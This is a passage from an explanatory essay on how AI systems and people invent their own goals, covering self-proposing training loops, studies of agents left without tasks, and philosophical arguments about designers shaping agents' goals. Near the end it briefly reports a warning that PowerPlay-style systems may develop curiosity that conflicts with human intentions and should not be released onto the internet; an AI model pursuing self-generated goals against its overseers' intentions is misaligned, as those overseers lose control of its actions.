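On the original 274 problems, the success rate for single attempts rose to 65.6%, compared with 34.5% for a model that practised only on the given problems. Training never used the human-written solutions. On two collections of problems that the system had not started from, the success rates were 25.3% and 16.2%, compared with 11.0% on each for the model that practised only on the given problems. Several small rounds worked better than one large one. With 1,000 new problems in total, the success rate on the original problems was 21.0% after a single round and 42.3% when the researchers spread them over five rounds.

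Wilf and colleagues then removed parts of the system. Without the proof checker, the solver also trained on wrong solutions, and the average over all their measures fell from 43.3 to 27.9. Without the difficulty labels, which guided what problems were written, the average fell only to 40.9. The labels gave weak control over difficulty anyway, since the solver succeeded on 55% of attempts at problems meant to be easy and 36% of attempts at problems meant to be hard.

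| Propose, Solve, Verify | Content | Who set it |
|---|---|---|
| What the language can express | Requirements on a program's inputs and outputs that Verus can state | The makers of Verus, and the researchers who chose it |
| What the filters remove | Duplicates and badly formed specifications | The researchers |
| What the sampler favours | Specifications like the 12 in the prompt, with an intended balance of difficulty | Alibaba, which trained the model, the people who wrote the original problems, and the researchers, who wrote the prompt and set the balance |

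### Whether the tasks stay varied

A universal language is of little use if the sampler keeps producing the same few tasks. In Absolute Zero, Zhao and colleagues tracked how much each new program differed in structure from the examples in its prompt, and how rarely its answer had come up before. Both measures rose during training, as did two measures of program complexity, although none of the four was part of the reward. Adding explicit rewards for variety or complexity made no significant difference to the final scores. The choice of examples mattered more. When the prompt favoured recent tasks instead of drawing uniformly from the whole archive, they saw signs that the tasks might collapse into a narrow range.

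The Verus experiments also suggest that the results depend heavily on the examples. When the examples changed as the collection grew, 45.3% of the proposed specifications were unique and the rest were repeats. With a fixed set of examples, only 29.3% were unique, and the average score fell from 43.3 to 38.7.

OMNI-EPIC's two measures are running totals, which can level off but cannot fall. Both kept growing, but over no more than 200 rounds without training and a few dozen with it. A 50-by-50 grid has 2,500 cells, so 200 tasks could fill at most 8% of it, and the experiment could not have shown the system running out of empty cells. Absolute Zero trained for 500 steps. These runs show that the supply of new tasks doesn't run out immediately, but they are too short to support the claim that it is endless.

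All three systems used language models from 2024, and some of their limits have probably changed since. Faldor and colleagues checked success with code because the models they tried could not reliably judge it from images. This excluded tasks that are hard to check with code, such as arranging boxes to look like an elephant. In SIMA 2, Gemini already scores attempts from video. Faldor and colleagues also expected that cycles of rejected proposals would be less likely with models that could read the whole archive at once.

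Newer work has also tried to do without the pre-trained model. The adaptive generator of Cowsik and colleagues started from random weights, so its early tasks did not come from human text. But predicting bytes is a much narrower task than kicking a ball or meeting a specification. For tasks that involve acting in a world or writing useful software, the working systems described here still get their first task ideas from text that people wrote.

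## What people and language models choose when free to invent goals

People also invent their own goals. One can treat a person, like a language model, as a sampler over an open-ended goal space. Either could propose an endless variety of goals, but proposes some far more often than others. Researchers collect goals and count them because they can't read a person's probabilities directly, and a language model spreads the probability of one goal over many wordings.

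A goal's absence from a sample doesn't prove that it is outside the support. If a kind of goal has probability *p*, a sample of *n* goals misses it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A kind of goal that 3% of people would choose therefore has a 5% chance of never appearing among 98 goals.

### Games for a child's bedroom

Some people choose very unusual goals. Davidson and colleagues mention Gareth Wild, who set out to park in every spot of a supermarket car park. The researchers wanted to see what people propose when everyone has the same things to play with, so they ran the experiment on which the robot's room is loosely based. Participants recruited online explored a simulated bedroom full of toys until they had an idea for a game, which could use only what was in the room. They then described how to set up the room, how to play and how to score, and could try the game and revise it.

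Most participants used objects in common-sense ways, throwing balls and stacking blocks, although the instructions didn't tell them to. A few designed games about throwing blocks, but nobody designed one that involved stacking balls or throwing the chair or the laptop. The game language can express all of these games, so their absence reflects what participants chose.

Every program in that language has a section of *preferences*, which describe what should happen, and a section of scoring rules. It can also include a setup and a condition that ends the game. To see which parts people reuse, Davidson and colleagues broke the preferences into *structures*. A structure is a time word and the condition it applies to, ignoring which objects are involved, so "once the player holds a ball" and "once the player holds a block" count as the same structure.

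The 98 games contain 126 different structures. The five most common account for 47.5% of all uses. Three of these together describe a throw into a bin. The player holds an object, it moves without anyone holding it, and it ends up in the bin. Half of the structures (63) occur only once. Two of these come from a single preference in one game, which requires the player to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk.

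These figures also give a rough idea of how much the sample missed. The 63 structures that occur once make up about 12% of all uses. A rule from Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses this share to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. The rule assumes independent draws, and structures in the same game are not independent, but it suggests that about one in eight structures in the next person's game would be new. People's choices are concentrated on a few patterns, and 98 games are far too few to list the rest.

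The exact percentages depend on the language in which Davidson and colleagues wrote the games, though the observation that people often throw balls at bins does not. If the language had a single built-in operation for "throw into", three of the five most common structures would merge into one. Priors based on program length depend on the choice of reference machine in the same way.

### A generator trained on people's games

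Davidson and colleagues then built a program that invents games. It has to turn 98 examples into a preference over an infinite set of programs, and it does so with a *fitness function*, a score for how much a program resembles the ones people wrote:

*f*(*g*) = θ₁ · φ₁(*g*) + … + θ₈₉ · φ₈₉(*g*)

Each φ is a feature of the game *g*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and each θ is a learned weight. Some features describe the size and depth of the program. Others check for redundant conditions or measure how typical the program's symbol sequences are of the human games. Two features estimate whether a game is physically possible by checking how many of its conditions somebody met in 382 recordings of participants in the room.

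The weights come from comparing good games with bad ones. Davidson and colleagues made 1,024 corrupted copies of each human game by deleting a randomly chosen part of the program and letting the grammar grow a random replacement. The result usually follows the rules of the language but makes little sense. Training then minimises

loss = −log( e^*f*(*g*) / (e^*f*(*g*) + Σ e^*f*(*c*)) )

where *g* is a human game and the sum runs over corrupted games *c*. With a single corrupted game that scores the same as the human one, the loss is 0.69. If the human game scores 5 points higher, the loss is 0.007, so training mostly works on the corrupted games that are still hard to tell from real ones.

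The MAP-Elites algorithm then searches for games with high fitness. Like the earlier search for varied robot behaviours, it keeps the best item found for each cell of a grid. The 2,000 cells differ in which of nine typical activities a game includes, how many preferences it has and whether it needs a setup. At each step, the algorithm changes part of a randomly chosen stored game and keeps the result if it is the best so far for its cell. The search starts from random programs, so only the fitness function guides it towards games like those people invent.

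Davidson and colleagues also tested a much simpler sampler. It drew as many programs as the full search had tried, but it drew them from the grammar alone, using each rule as often as people had. These programs filled few cells and had low fitness. Matching how often people use each part is evidently not enough to produce a sensible game, because a person who writes "throw" goes on to choose a ball, a target and a score that belong together. The results also became much worse when Davidson and colleagues removed the features that measure physical possibility or how well the parts of a game fit together.

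### How people rated the generated games

The 98 human games fall into only 47 of the 2,000 cells. Davidson and colleagues call a generated game *matched* if its cell also contains a human game and *unmatched* otherwise. One matched game gives the player 30 seconds to land as many balls as possible on the top shelf. One unmatched game combines stacking blocks with throwing golf balls at a bin and subtracts points for every ball that lands in the bin.

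One hundred people rated 30 human games, 30 matched games and 30 unmatched ones on seven five-point scales, without knowing which were which. GPT-4 had turned all the programs into English, including the human ones, so the writing style didn't reveal the source.

- Human and matched games received similar ratings, with no statistically significant difference on any of the seven scales.
- Unmatched games got lower ratings than both on four scales: how easy they were to understand, how much fun they would be to play, how much fun they would be to watch, and how human-like they seemed.
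- The three groups did not differ significantly in creativity, difficulty or how helpful they would be for learning about the room.

The raters often disagreed, and finding no difference between two groups of 30 games doesn't prove there is none. The gap for unmatched games is better supported. It may be an underestimate, because Davidson and colleagues dropped the ten unmatched games with the lowest fitness before the analysis, and games with lower fitness tended to get lower ratings for fun and human-likeness.

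A cell may be empty because the sample was small, not because people would avoid that kind of game. The 98 participants could have filled at most 98 of the 2,000 cells, or about 5%. But the ratings suggest that sample size doesn't fully explain at least some of the empty cells. The parts of the unmatched games often make sense separately but don't work together as a game, as with the golf balls.

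Games with higher fitness seemed more human-like and more fun, but less creative. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the fitness function probably gives its highest scores to the most typical games. A sampler that learns what people usually choose will therefore underrate the unusual half of the structures, unless something else pushes it away from typical games, as the cells do here.

### What the game language leaves out

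Davidson and colleagues designed the language by starting from an existing language for planning problems and adding elements when a participant's game needed them. Because of this, the language fits these 98 games well, but it gives little evidence about the goals people would have described in another setting.

The procedure also excludes games for two or more people, like tag, and goals that aren't games, such as working out how to turn on the light in a rented flat. Each game has one program, so the procedure doesn't capture how two listeners can understand the same rules differently. To choose the features in the fitness function, Davidson and colleagues looked at corrupted games that scored too high, added features to catch the mistakes, and removed features that the function barely used.

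A second experiment needed a new version of the language. In *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected 394 goals for a two-dimensional game like *Angry Birds*, in which the player launches a ball at bins, conveyor belts, magnets and portals. One participant's goal was to land the ball in a basket for 10 points, with 2 more for breaking a box. A language model drafted a program for each goal, and the researchers checked and corrected it. They acknowledge that the language's building blocks may not match the ones people think with.

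A player in this game chooses one of 100 strengths and one of 360 angles, so the researchers could compute the score of all 36,000 possible shots under every goal. More complicated goals rewarded a slightly larger share of the shots, although the correlation was weak (about 0.2). People seem to make their goals longer partly by adding small bonuses, which make it easier to score something.

The researchers also tried to infer from a player's shots which of several goals the player was pursuing. In principle, this requires a prior over goals, because a shot that fits two goals equally well is more likely to come from the one people choose more often. They treated all the candidates as equally likely and left a better prior to future work.

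### People and a language model with the same room

If language models learn from people what is worth doing, they might propose similar goals. *Mind the Gap* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared 176 people with GPT-4o, the model that filtered tasks in OMNI-EPIC. Each person saw a list of objects in an imaginary living room and had to invent at least three tasks to pass the time with them, each with a goal and a scoring system. Half of the participants saw 32 objects and the rest saw 25. Half of the rooms also contained another person, and the others contained a mannequin.

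The participants first filled in questionnaires about their values and thinking style. People who valued new experiences more than tradition and security invented tasks that other people rated as more novel and more fun. People with a systematic thinking style did better in the sparser room, and those with an intuitive style did better in the fuller one. A short questionnaire can therefore partly predict how the distribution of goals varies from person to person.

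Lu and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same assignment in two versions. The first contained only the task, and the second added one participant's questionnaire results, so that the model stood in for each of the 176 people in turn.

| Share of tasks | People | GPT-4o, task only | GPT-4o, with a person's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxing or doing household activities | 32% | 3% | 5% |
| Playing music | 1% | 13% | 11% |
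| Involving another player, when another person is in the room | 58% | 29% | 24% |

The profiles hardly changed the results. With them, GPT-4o proposed slightly more household tasks but even fewer social ones, and 74% of its tasks were mental or artistic. People divided their tasks more evenly between these, physical activities and relaxation. They suggested pillow fights and guessing games, and used everyday objects such as coat hangers in ways the model almost never did.

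A separate group of 75 people rated the tasks without knowing who had written them. They found the model's tasks more mentally demanding, less physically demanding, more novel and more fun than the human ones. This complicates using human taste to keep a sampler close to human goals, because an interestingness filter that kept whatever people found novel and fun would favour the model's tasks over people's own.

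Lu and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's lack of a body and of motives of its own. Their data fit this explanation but also others, and they themselves suggest that training on human ratings may have made the model prefer impressive ideas to ordinary ones, such as resting or cleaning. They tested only one model and one way of telling it about a person's values. The people also had to imagine the room, so the experiment compares descriptions of tasks, not what anyone would actually do there. The raters saw all 575 human tasks but only the first task the model wrote for each profile, and its later tasks may have differed.

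### Three patterns in agents without a task

GPT-4o was still told to invent something to do. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task and ran six models from four companies three times each. The agents' only tools let them store notes and message a human operator, who answered but rarely started a conversation. Each time an agent finished a response, the system restarted it with its earlier thoughts, for ten cycles in all.

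Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In the first, the agent gives itself a project and works through it. One agent running OpenAI's o3 read about ant colonies, designed an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave warning signals, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run code, so it went through the program step by step and found four mistakes. In the second, the agent experiments on itself. One running Gemini predicted its own first action in the next cycle, got it wrong and changed the experiment. In the third, the agent philosophises about its own nature. One running Claude Opus 4.1 took up the old puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks have been replaced, and concluded that its identity was more like a jazz improvisation than a ship.

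| Model | Company | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | OpenAI | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Three of the six models showed the same pattern in all three of their runs. If each run's pattern had been drawn at random in the overall proportions, a given model would have done this about 13% of the time, and at least three of the six would have done so about 3% of the time. The agent pursued a project in all six runs of OpenAI's models and studied itself in all six runs of Anthropic's models.

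Part of this consistency may come from the low temperatures. Szeider ran all the models at temperatures between 0 and 0.2, so three runs from the same starting text should resemble each other. But Grok 4 showed a different pattern in each run, even at a temperature of 0.

The agents also received more direction than "left alone" suggests. The prompt describes the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and includes the instruction "you must proactively choose what to explore". It also explains that the agent exists in cycles and keeps memories between them, which makes its own nature an obvious topic. With no files, objects or internet, the agents had little else to explore. The operator's answers added direction too. When a Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent can investigate whatever interests it, and the agent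 chose "emergence" as its first topic. The agents running Anthropic's models sent about eight messages per run, while those running o3 sent fewer than one.

*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* gave its agent files to work with, and the agent invented more practical tasks. The agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small model with four billion weights. Before each run, a prompt told it to propose a task if the user had not given it one. Over several runs, it chose to write small programs, including a calculator, a temperature converter, a tool that makes up passwords, tests for leap years, palindromes and primes, and several programs that recognise square numbers. According to the paper, these tasks are common in the model's training data.

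The agent's memory affected its choices as much as its training did. If it forgot to record that it had finished a task, it often proposed the same task again in the next run. It explored its folder only when the prompt encouraged it to, and then it often got stuck reading the same files. When a user asked for more novelty, the agent's next tasks changed, but it didn't write the request down, so the effect soon wore off. The researchers describe these behaviours without counting them, so it is unknown how often the agent would choose a particular task, such as writing a calculator.

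### Newer models on an island

Several groups have repeated such experiments with models from 2026. Cloos and colleagues put agents on an island with far more to do than a notebook and an operator allow. The thirteen agents in the main experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and started from identical conditions. Every hour, the system reset the island and each agent's working memory, but the agents kept their notes.

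The same kinds of activity came up in many runs. Agents built towers, climbed hills, laid out pictures on the ground, played versions of human sports and tested the physics of their world. Sometimes they did nothing and answered the automatic request to continue with a single full stop. The mix varied widely from agent to agent. Agent 12 drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive hours, including an anchor, a butterfly and a sailboat. Each time, it read its list of earlier figures and picked one that was not on it.

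An agent's notes therefore act as part of its sampler. Twelve of the thirteen agents wrote down a way of combining a jump with a movement that got them onto high platforms. Agent 12 never did, and it never got onto a platform in thirty hours. Another agent had noted, wrongly, that placing blocks isn't a reliable way to stack them. When Cloos and colleagues later gave it a building task, its towers were among the lowest, but it built higher after they deleted this belief from its notes.

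The activities the agents chose for themselves also made them better at at least some tasks that other people set. Cloos and colleagues asked them to move as many objects as possible to the highest point on the island within an hour. Agents with thirty hours' experience moved 10.3 objects on average, while new agents moved 3.5.

The agents were still nudged towards play by a file they read at the start of each session, which told them that they were curious, loved exploring and "get bored easily". All thirteen agents in the main experiment had this file. Cloos and colleagues ran five more without it, and with a shorter prompt, to see how much it mattered. The activities came largely from human culture and included bowling, basketball, clock faces, Christmas trees and the constellation Orion, none of which had anything to do with the island. Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents did more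 than replay their training, because they discovered facts about a new world and used them later. That is convincing for the physics experiments, but the choice of bowling over a game that no human has played suggests that the training text strongly influences which goals come to mind.

They also compared models by having a language model judge how playful the first ten hours of each run were. Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model from the same company. They ran five agents each on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and found that the tendency to play varied between models. But each company's model ran in that company's own coding assistant, with its own standard instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the model from that of the assistant.

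### Agents that read and do nothing

Other agents did far less when free to choose. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave ten smaller or older models folders of realistic public-service documents, such as a city's budget proposals or a hospital's staffing tables. The prompts were short, including "Do what you want." and "You have no assigned task." Each agent had up to 50 turns to list, read and write files and run simple programs.

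In 80.3% of the 1,800 runs, the agent wrote nothing and continued until it ran out of turns or time. In 18.7%, it produced a file or set itself a task. The agents read the documents in nearly every run and often reread them. When the prompt asked for a short summary instead, 86% of runs produced something, although only half of the agents read the documents first.

How often the agents produced something varied much more between models than between the four kinds of documents. Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights never produced anything, while Apertus, with 8 billion weights, did so in 90% of its runs. But in more than half of all its runs, Apertus wrote only filler, such as an empty template. The agents produced something about equally often in an empty folder (16.0% of runs). The models that did so most often there also did so most often among the documents, but individual models' rates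 still differed between the two settings. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 10.7% in the empty folder to 32.2% among the documents, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights fell from 49.3% to 33.9%.

Some of the agents may have been inactive because they were waiting for instructions. In 32.4% of the runs, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it needed to know what to do. Kozachek and Srivastava gave it no way to ask, so they had to record these runs as inaction. Most of these models were trained as assistants, and waiting is a reasonable choice for an assistant that has no request. If so, many of these models are most likely to choose no goal at all, which a study that collects only stated goals could easily miss.

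Claude Sonnet 4 was tested in two of these studies and behaved very differently in each. In Szeider's runs, it spent ten cycles investigating itself. In Kozachek and Srivastava's study, it typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped. Szeider's system restarted the agent after every response and told it to choose something to explore. Cloos and colleagues likewise prompted their agents to continue whenever they stopped. Both studies of Sonnet 4 used the same weights, so much of what looks like a model's own preference comes from the prompt, the tools and the loop around it.

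Longer experiments don't remove the problem. *OpenLife* (2026) describes language-model agents that ran for a long time with access to the open world. At first they almost only reacted to events, and later they reacted more to each other, but self-started activity stayed low. The researchers removed instructions that discouraged autonomy and gave the agents a basic income of 15 dollars a day. They blame the low activity partly on the agents' software and partly on the world, which offers an agent hardly any way to earn money. The agents became more distinct over time, which *OpenLife* attributes to their different concerns rather than to stable personalities. Similarly, the thirteen copies on the island developed different habits from the same start.

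### Which part of training is responsible

These studies agree that the choices cluster, and that they cluster differently for different models. None of them shows why, and the researchers offer several explanations:

- The model repeats what is common in its training text, as *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* suggests for the calculators.
- Training on human ratings discourages ordinary activities, as Lu and colleagues suggest for the missing household tasks.
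- Training rewards finished work, as Szeider suggests for the projects of GPT-5 and o3.

All three explanations are plausible, but observing finished models can't tell them apart, because they all predict the same behaviour. A model that philosophises whenever it has no task might do so because it has read many stories about thinking machines, because its company trained it to be reflective, or because the prompt mentioned its memory. Comparing models from different companies doesn't help either, because they differ in all of these respects at once.

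A better experiment would save a copy of one model after each stage of training and give every copy the same prompt and the same world. If the calculators appeared in the earliest copy, they would come from the training text. If they appeared only after the model had learned to solve assigned problems, they would come from that stage. The comparison would still be slightly imperfect, because a model that has only learned to continue text doesn't treat a prompt as an instruction.

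*Look Before You Leap* (2026) comes closest to evidence about a cause of the passivity that Kozachek and Srivastava observed. The researchers put language models into three text-based worlds for up to 100 steps without a task, and measured what share of a list of places, objects and situations each model discovered. Models with openly available weights explored little, and reinforcement learning on set tasks could reduce their exploration further. This suggests that such training is one reason for the passivity. However, the researchers measured exploration, and an agent could explore a whole world without knowing what it wants to do there.

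## Whether choosing the probabilities amounts to choosing the goals

An agent might be able to write any program and still keep writing calculators. Some people would say that its designer has not constrained it, while others would say that the constraint is hidden in the probabilities.

The *removal argument*:

1. To constrain an agent's goals is to exclude some of them.
2. A universal goal space excludes no goal that a program could score.
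3. So a designer who supplies a universal goal space does not constrain the agent's goals.

The *relocation argument*:

1. Every sampler over infinitely many goals makes some goals more probable than others.
2. The designer sets these probabilities, or inherits them from something she picked, such as a programming language or a language model.
3. The probabilities determine how often each goal comes up.
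4. So the designer still shapes which goals the agent pursues.

Someone could accept both conclusions if "constrain" means "exclude" and "shape" means something weaker. The disagreement is over whether exclusion is the only constraint that matters and how close shaping goals comes to choosing them.

### Probabilities too small to matter

Suppose a goal has probability 2⁻²⁰⁰ per draw, and a machine has drawn a billion goals a second since the universe began 13.8 billion years ago. It has made about 4 × 10²⁶ draws, and the chance that the goal has ever come up is about 3 × 10⁻³⁴.

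A goal is *practically excluded* for an agent if the agent's chance of ever drawing it in its working life is below some small threshold, such as 1%. If each draw has probability *p* of producing the goal, the chance of drawing it at least once in *N* draws is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, or roughly *Np* when *Np* is small. With a 1% threshold, the cutoff for a robot that draws one goal a second for ten years is a probability of about 2⁻³⁵ per draw. For the machine that has run since the beginning of the universe, the cutoff is about 2⁻⁹⁵, which is only 60 bits lower even though the machine makes about a billion billion times as many draws.

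Practical exclusion acts as a constraint only when it applies to a whole kind of goal, with the probabilities of all the programs of that kind added up. A low probability for each program is not enough. If a sampler tosses a coin 200 times and reads the result as a program, every program has a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, but the sampler still draws one each time. If one program in ten involves the ball, the robot will often play with the ball, even if each particular ball game is practically excluded. If all the ball games together have a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the robot will almost certainly never play with the ball, just as if its designer had banned ball games.

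For an agent that learns, giving a goal a tiny probability is different from banning it, because learning can raise any probability except zero. But going from 2⁻²⁰⁰ to 1/2 would take 199 doublings, and the first of these would have to come from success at related goals.

The two also differ for an agent that takes suggestions. If a visitor writes a ball game as a program, a robot with a universal goal space can adopt it, but a robot whose language has no word for the ball cannot. A universal space therefore removes a real limit for agents that learn or have teachers, so the removal argument is right about them. It removes very little for an isolated agent with a fixed sampler.

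### Exclusion without influence, and influence without exclusion

Philosophers of free will have long used examples in which a person has no alternatives yet seems to act freely. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) describes one of the kind that Harry Frankfurt made famous in 1969. A neuroscientist secretly monitors Frank's brain and will force him to make a certain choice if he isn't about to make it himself. Frank makes the choice unprompted, so the neuroscientist does nothing. Frank could not have chosen otherwise, but many philosophers think he is responsible, since he would have deliberated the same way without the neuroscientist.

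The robot's designer could do something similar by installing a filter that deletes every goal except "be at spot 3". If the robot draws that goal first, the filter has no effect, though it would have deleted any other goal.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, adapts an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Manipulators give Paru, a very kind woman, a killer's values overnight. The next day, the laws of nature leave it open until the last moment whether she will kill one neighbour, kill his twin or fall unconscious. She kills the first neighbour. Anyone who thinks Paru is not responsible has to accept that the manipulators' influence remains even when chance decides between several open options. By the same reasoning, a random draw does not free a robot from the influence of the person who set the odds.

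Philosophers devised these examples to test judgements about moral responsibility, and few people would hold a ball-throwing robot morally responsible. The examples may still be relevant to goals. De Marco and Cyr report John Martin Fischer's suggestion that our intuitions about manipulated people are about their autonomy rather than their responsibility. He thinks people can be responsible without being autonomous.

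### Influence, foresight and control

The relocation argument establishes that the designer has some effect on the agent's goals. To say that she chose them is a stronger claim, and it helps to separate three things she might have:

- *Influence*: if she had made a different choice, the agent would have drawn different goals.
- *Foresight*: she can tell in advance which goals the agent is likely to draw.
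- *Control*: she can decide which goals she wants the agent to have and then bring that about.

| Sampler | Influence | Foresight | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-sided die over ten spots | Yes | She knows the exact odds | Full control of the odds |
| Universal prior with nearly all its weight on one goal | Yes | Nearly perfect | Nearly full |
| Random programs in BF | Yes, through the language and the filters | Little, since many programs are hard to understand even after someone has read them | Little |
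| Language model with a prompt | Yes, through the choice of model and prompt | Some, such as expecting calculators | Partial |
| PowerPlay | Yes, through the search order and the set of tasks | Little | Partial, by inserting tasks |

Schmidhuber warns that systems built on PowerPlay will change "in a way hard to predict", and that their curiosity may sometimes conflict with human intentions. He advises against letting a general version loose on the internet. The designer of such a system has a lot of influence, but it would be odd to say she chose the goals it will have after a year.

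In a story by the philosopher Mele, the designer has all three. The goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in 30 years. She knows the complete state of a deterministic universe and its laws, and she builds a zygote that will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Bernie is exactly like Ernie, except that his zygote formed in the ordinary way. According to De Marco and Cyr, many people will think that Ernie is less responsible than Bernie for the same act, or not responsible at all.

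No real designer can predict outcomes perfectly, as Diana can. Deery and Nahmias argue in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails* that perfect prediction would not be possible in a world with laws like ours, even if that world were deterministic. Goal programs add another difficulty, because no procedure can work out in general what an arbitrary program will do.

It is tempting to conclude that if the designer did not foresee a goal, it must belong to the agent. But De Marco and Cyr's other examples count against this. They start from Sally, a kind woman whose values a team of psychologists replaces with a killer's while she sleeps, and who murders her neighbour the next day. Then they vary the story:

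- The psychologists had the wrong address and meant to manipulate somebody else.
- They wanted their victim to bake a pie for the neighbour and made a mistake.
- A beginner does the operation and succeeds by pure luck.
- There are no psychologists, and a freak electromagnetic storm changes her values.

De Marco and Cyr suspect that anyone who excuses Sally in the original story will also excuse her in the versions with a mistake or a lucky beginner, and that many people will excuse the victim of the storm too. If so, the manipulators' foresight affects how much we blame them, but removing it does little to make the murder Sally's own doing. Similarly, a designer who samples random BF programs has not chosen the goal that comes up, but this doesn't show that the robot chose it, and perhaps nobody did.

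Some philosophers do not share these intuitions. They think being subject to another agent's will is what undermines responsibility, and they are often willing to say that the storm's victim is responsible. Gideon Yaffe emphasises that a manipulator, unlike a storm, tracks the victim and corrects any deviation. On his view, a designer who keeps watching the robot and discards goals she dislikes is more of a manipulator than one who sets a prior and leaves. De Marco and Cyr reply that Sally would be no freer if her manipulators died straight after the operation, and that very capable manipulators can do all their tracking while planning. A designer who tests a hundred priors and ships the one whose goals she likes has also done her tracking in advance.

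The designer's aim might matter in itself. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if AI systems come to have moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. A universal goal space would not answer this objection, because a designer can include every goal and still put nearly all the probability on serving people.

### When experience outweighs the starting point

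A middle position between removal and relocation is that every agent starts with a lopsided prior supplied by somebody else, but experience can shift the probabilities until the agent's own history accounts for more of its goals than the prior does.

Suppose the robot has three goals and starts with probabilities of 70% for "be at spot 3", 20% for landing the ball once and 10% for landing it twice. Its updating rule favours goals at which it is still improving. The robot soon stops improving at standing on spot 3, so the rule divides that goal's probability by 8. It leaves the probability of the one-landing goal unchanged and multiplies that of the two-landing goal by 4, because the robot keeps improving at landing the ball twice. After rescaling to sum to 100%, the probabilities are 13%, 29% and 58%.

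The calculation is easier to follow in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds:

log₂(odds now) = log₂(odds at the start) + bits from experience

The odds of spot 3 against two landings start at 7 to 1, which is 2.8 bits in favour of spot 3. Experience contributes 5 bits in the other direction, since 8 × 4 = 32 = 2⁵, leaving 2.2 bits in favour of two landings. The 2.8 bits from the prior stay in the total however much experience the robot gathers. A robot with the same experience but a different prior would always have different odds, even if the difference stopped mattering much in practice.

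Some philosophers think that an agent needs a history of its own before anything it does can count as fully its own. *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021) argues for such a positive condition on moral responsibility. If something similar holds for goals, the first goal the robot draws is not its own, but the ten-thousandth may be. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, defends a weaker, negative condition, which requires only that the agent *not* have a certain kind of history. The main example is a person who has built up a system of values over years, which manipulators then radically change overnight without consent.

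Mele stops there because there could be instant agents, who come into existence fully formed. One example is Athena, who appears by magic with beliefs, desires and values, and can shed any of her values at will. If she is possible, Mele sees no reason she couldn't hold her values autonomously from the first moment. Mele also imagines copies of normal people who wake up with a complete psychology and live for only a minute, and is undecided about whether they are responsible for their decisions.

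A newly built robot with a prior resembles an instant agent more than it resembles Sally, because it had no earlier values to erase. Mele's condition would therefore not count against its starting prior, but would apply more naturally if a technician reset the sampler after the robot had spent ten years developing its own preferences. The comparison with Athena also raises the question of whether the robot can shed a goal it started with. A sampler that lowers the weight of fruitless goals allows this to some extent, unlike a fixed one.

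*Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019) applies Mele's ideas to machines and reaches a less favourable verdict, arguing that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would lack autonomy because of its history. Frankfurt would regard all these histories as irrelevant. In passages that Mele quotes, Frankfurt writes that if a person wholeheartedly wants to do something, and the desire fits with the rest of their mind, it makes no difference how they came to have it. On that view, the relocation argument could be correct without showing that the robot's goals are not its own. But a robot would need some attitude towards its goals to be wholehearted about them, and a scoring rule with a probability attached does not supply one.

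### The updating rule had a designer too

The obvious objection to the middle position is that the designer also chose the rule by which experience changes the probabilities. Suppose she had written a rule that favours goals the robot achieves reliably. With the same prior and the same experience, it might multiply the weight of spot 3 by 4, leave one landing unchanged and divide the weight of two landings by 8. The probabilities would then be 93%, 7% and less than 1% respectively. The robot would mostly stand on spot 3, whereas under the original rule it would spend its time learning to throw.

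She could let the robot revise its own updating rule, but she would still have to write the rule for making revisions. PowerPlay goes partway in this direction. Schmidhuber notes that a sufficiently general solver could propose both the next task and the next version of itself, but the proposals would still have to meet conditions he laid down. Leike and Hutter met the same kind of regress in the search for a natural reference machine.

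If this objection succeeds, it applies to everyone, because no child chooses how its brain learns what it enjoys. Mele considers the principle that people are not responsible for an action if they are not responsible for any part of the inner condition that produced it. That principle must be false if newborn babies, who are responsible for nothing, grow into children who are responsible for some of what they do. Similarly, if a goal were an agent's own only when the agent chose the process that produced it, nobody would have goals of their own.

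The first of two ways to resist this reply is to accept the consequence. In the standard manipulation argument, Ernie is not responsible and no relevant difference separates him from ordinary people in a deterministic world, so those people are not responsible either. As De Marco and Cyr explain, Michael McKenna reasons in the opposite direction. He starts from ordinary people, about whose responsibility an open-minded inquirer should be undecided, and concludes that we should be undecided about manipulated people too. Neither direction gives a reason to treat robots differently from people merely because the robots inherited their learning rules.

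The other way is to find a relevant difference, most plausibly that somebody designed the robot's rule for a purpose. Ernie and Bernie differ in the same way, so the dispute returns to whether another agent's intentions matter. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, recommend comparing the agency of robots with that of children, animals and groups. The comparison with children is useful here because parents choose schools and toys partly to influence what their children will come to care about, and most people don't conclude that the children's interests are really the parents'.

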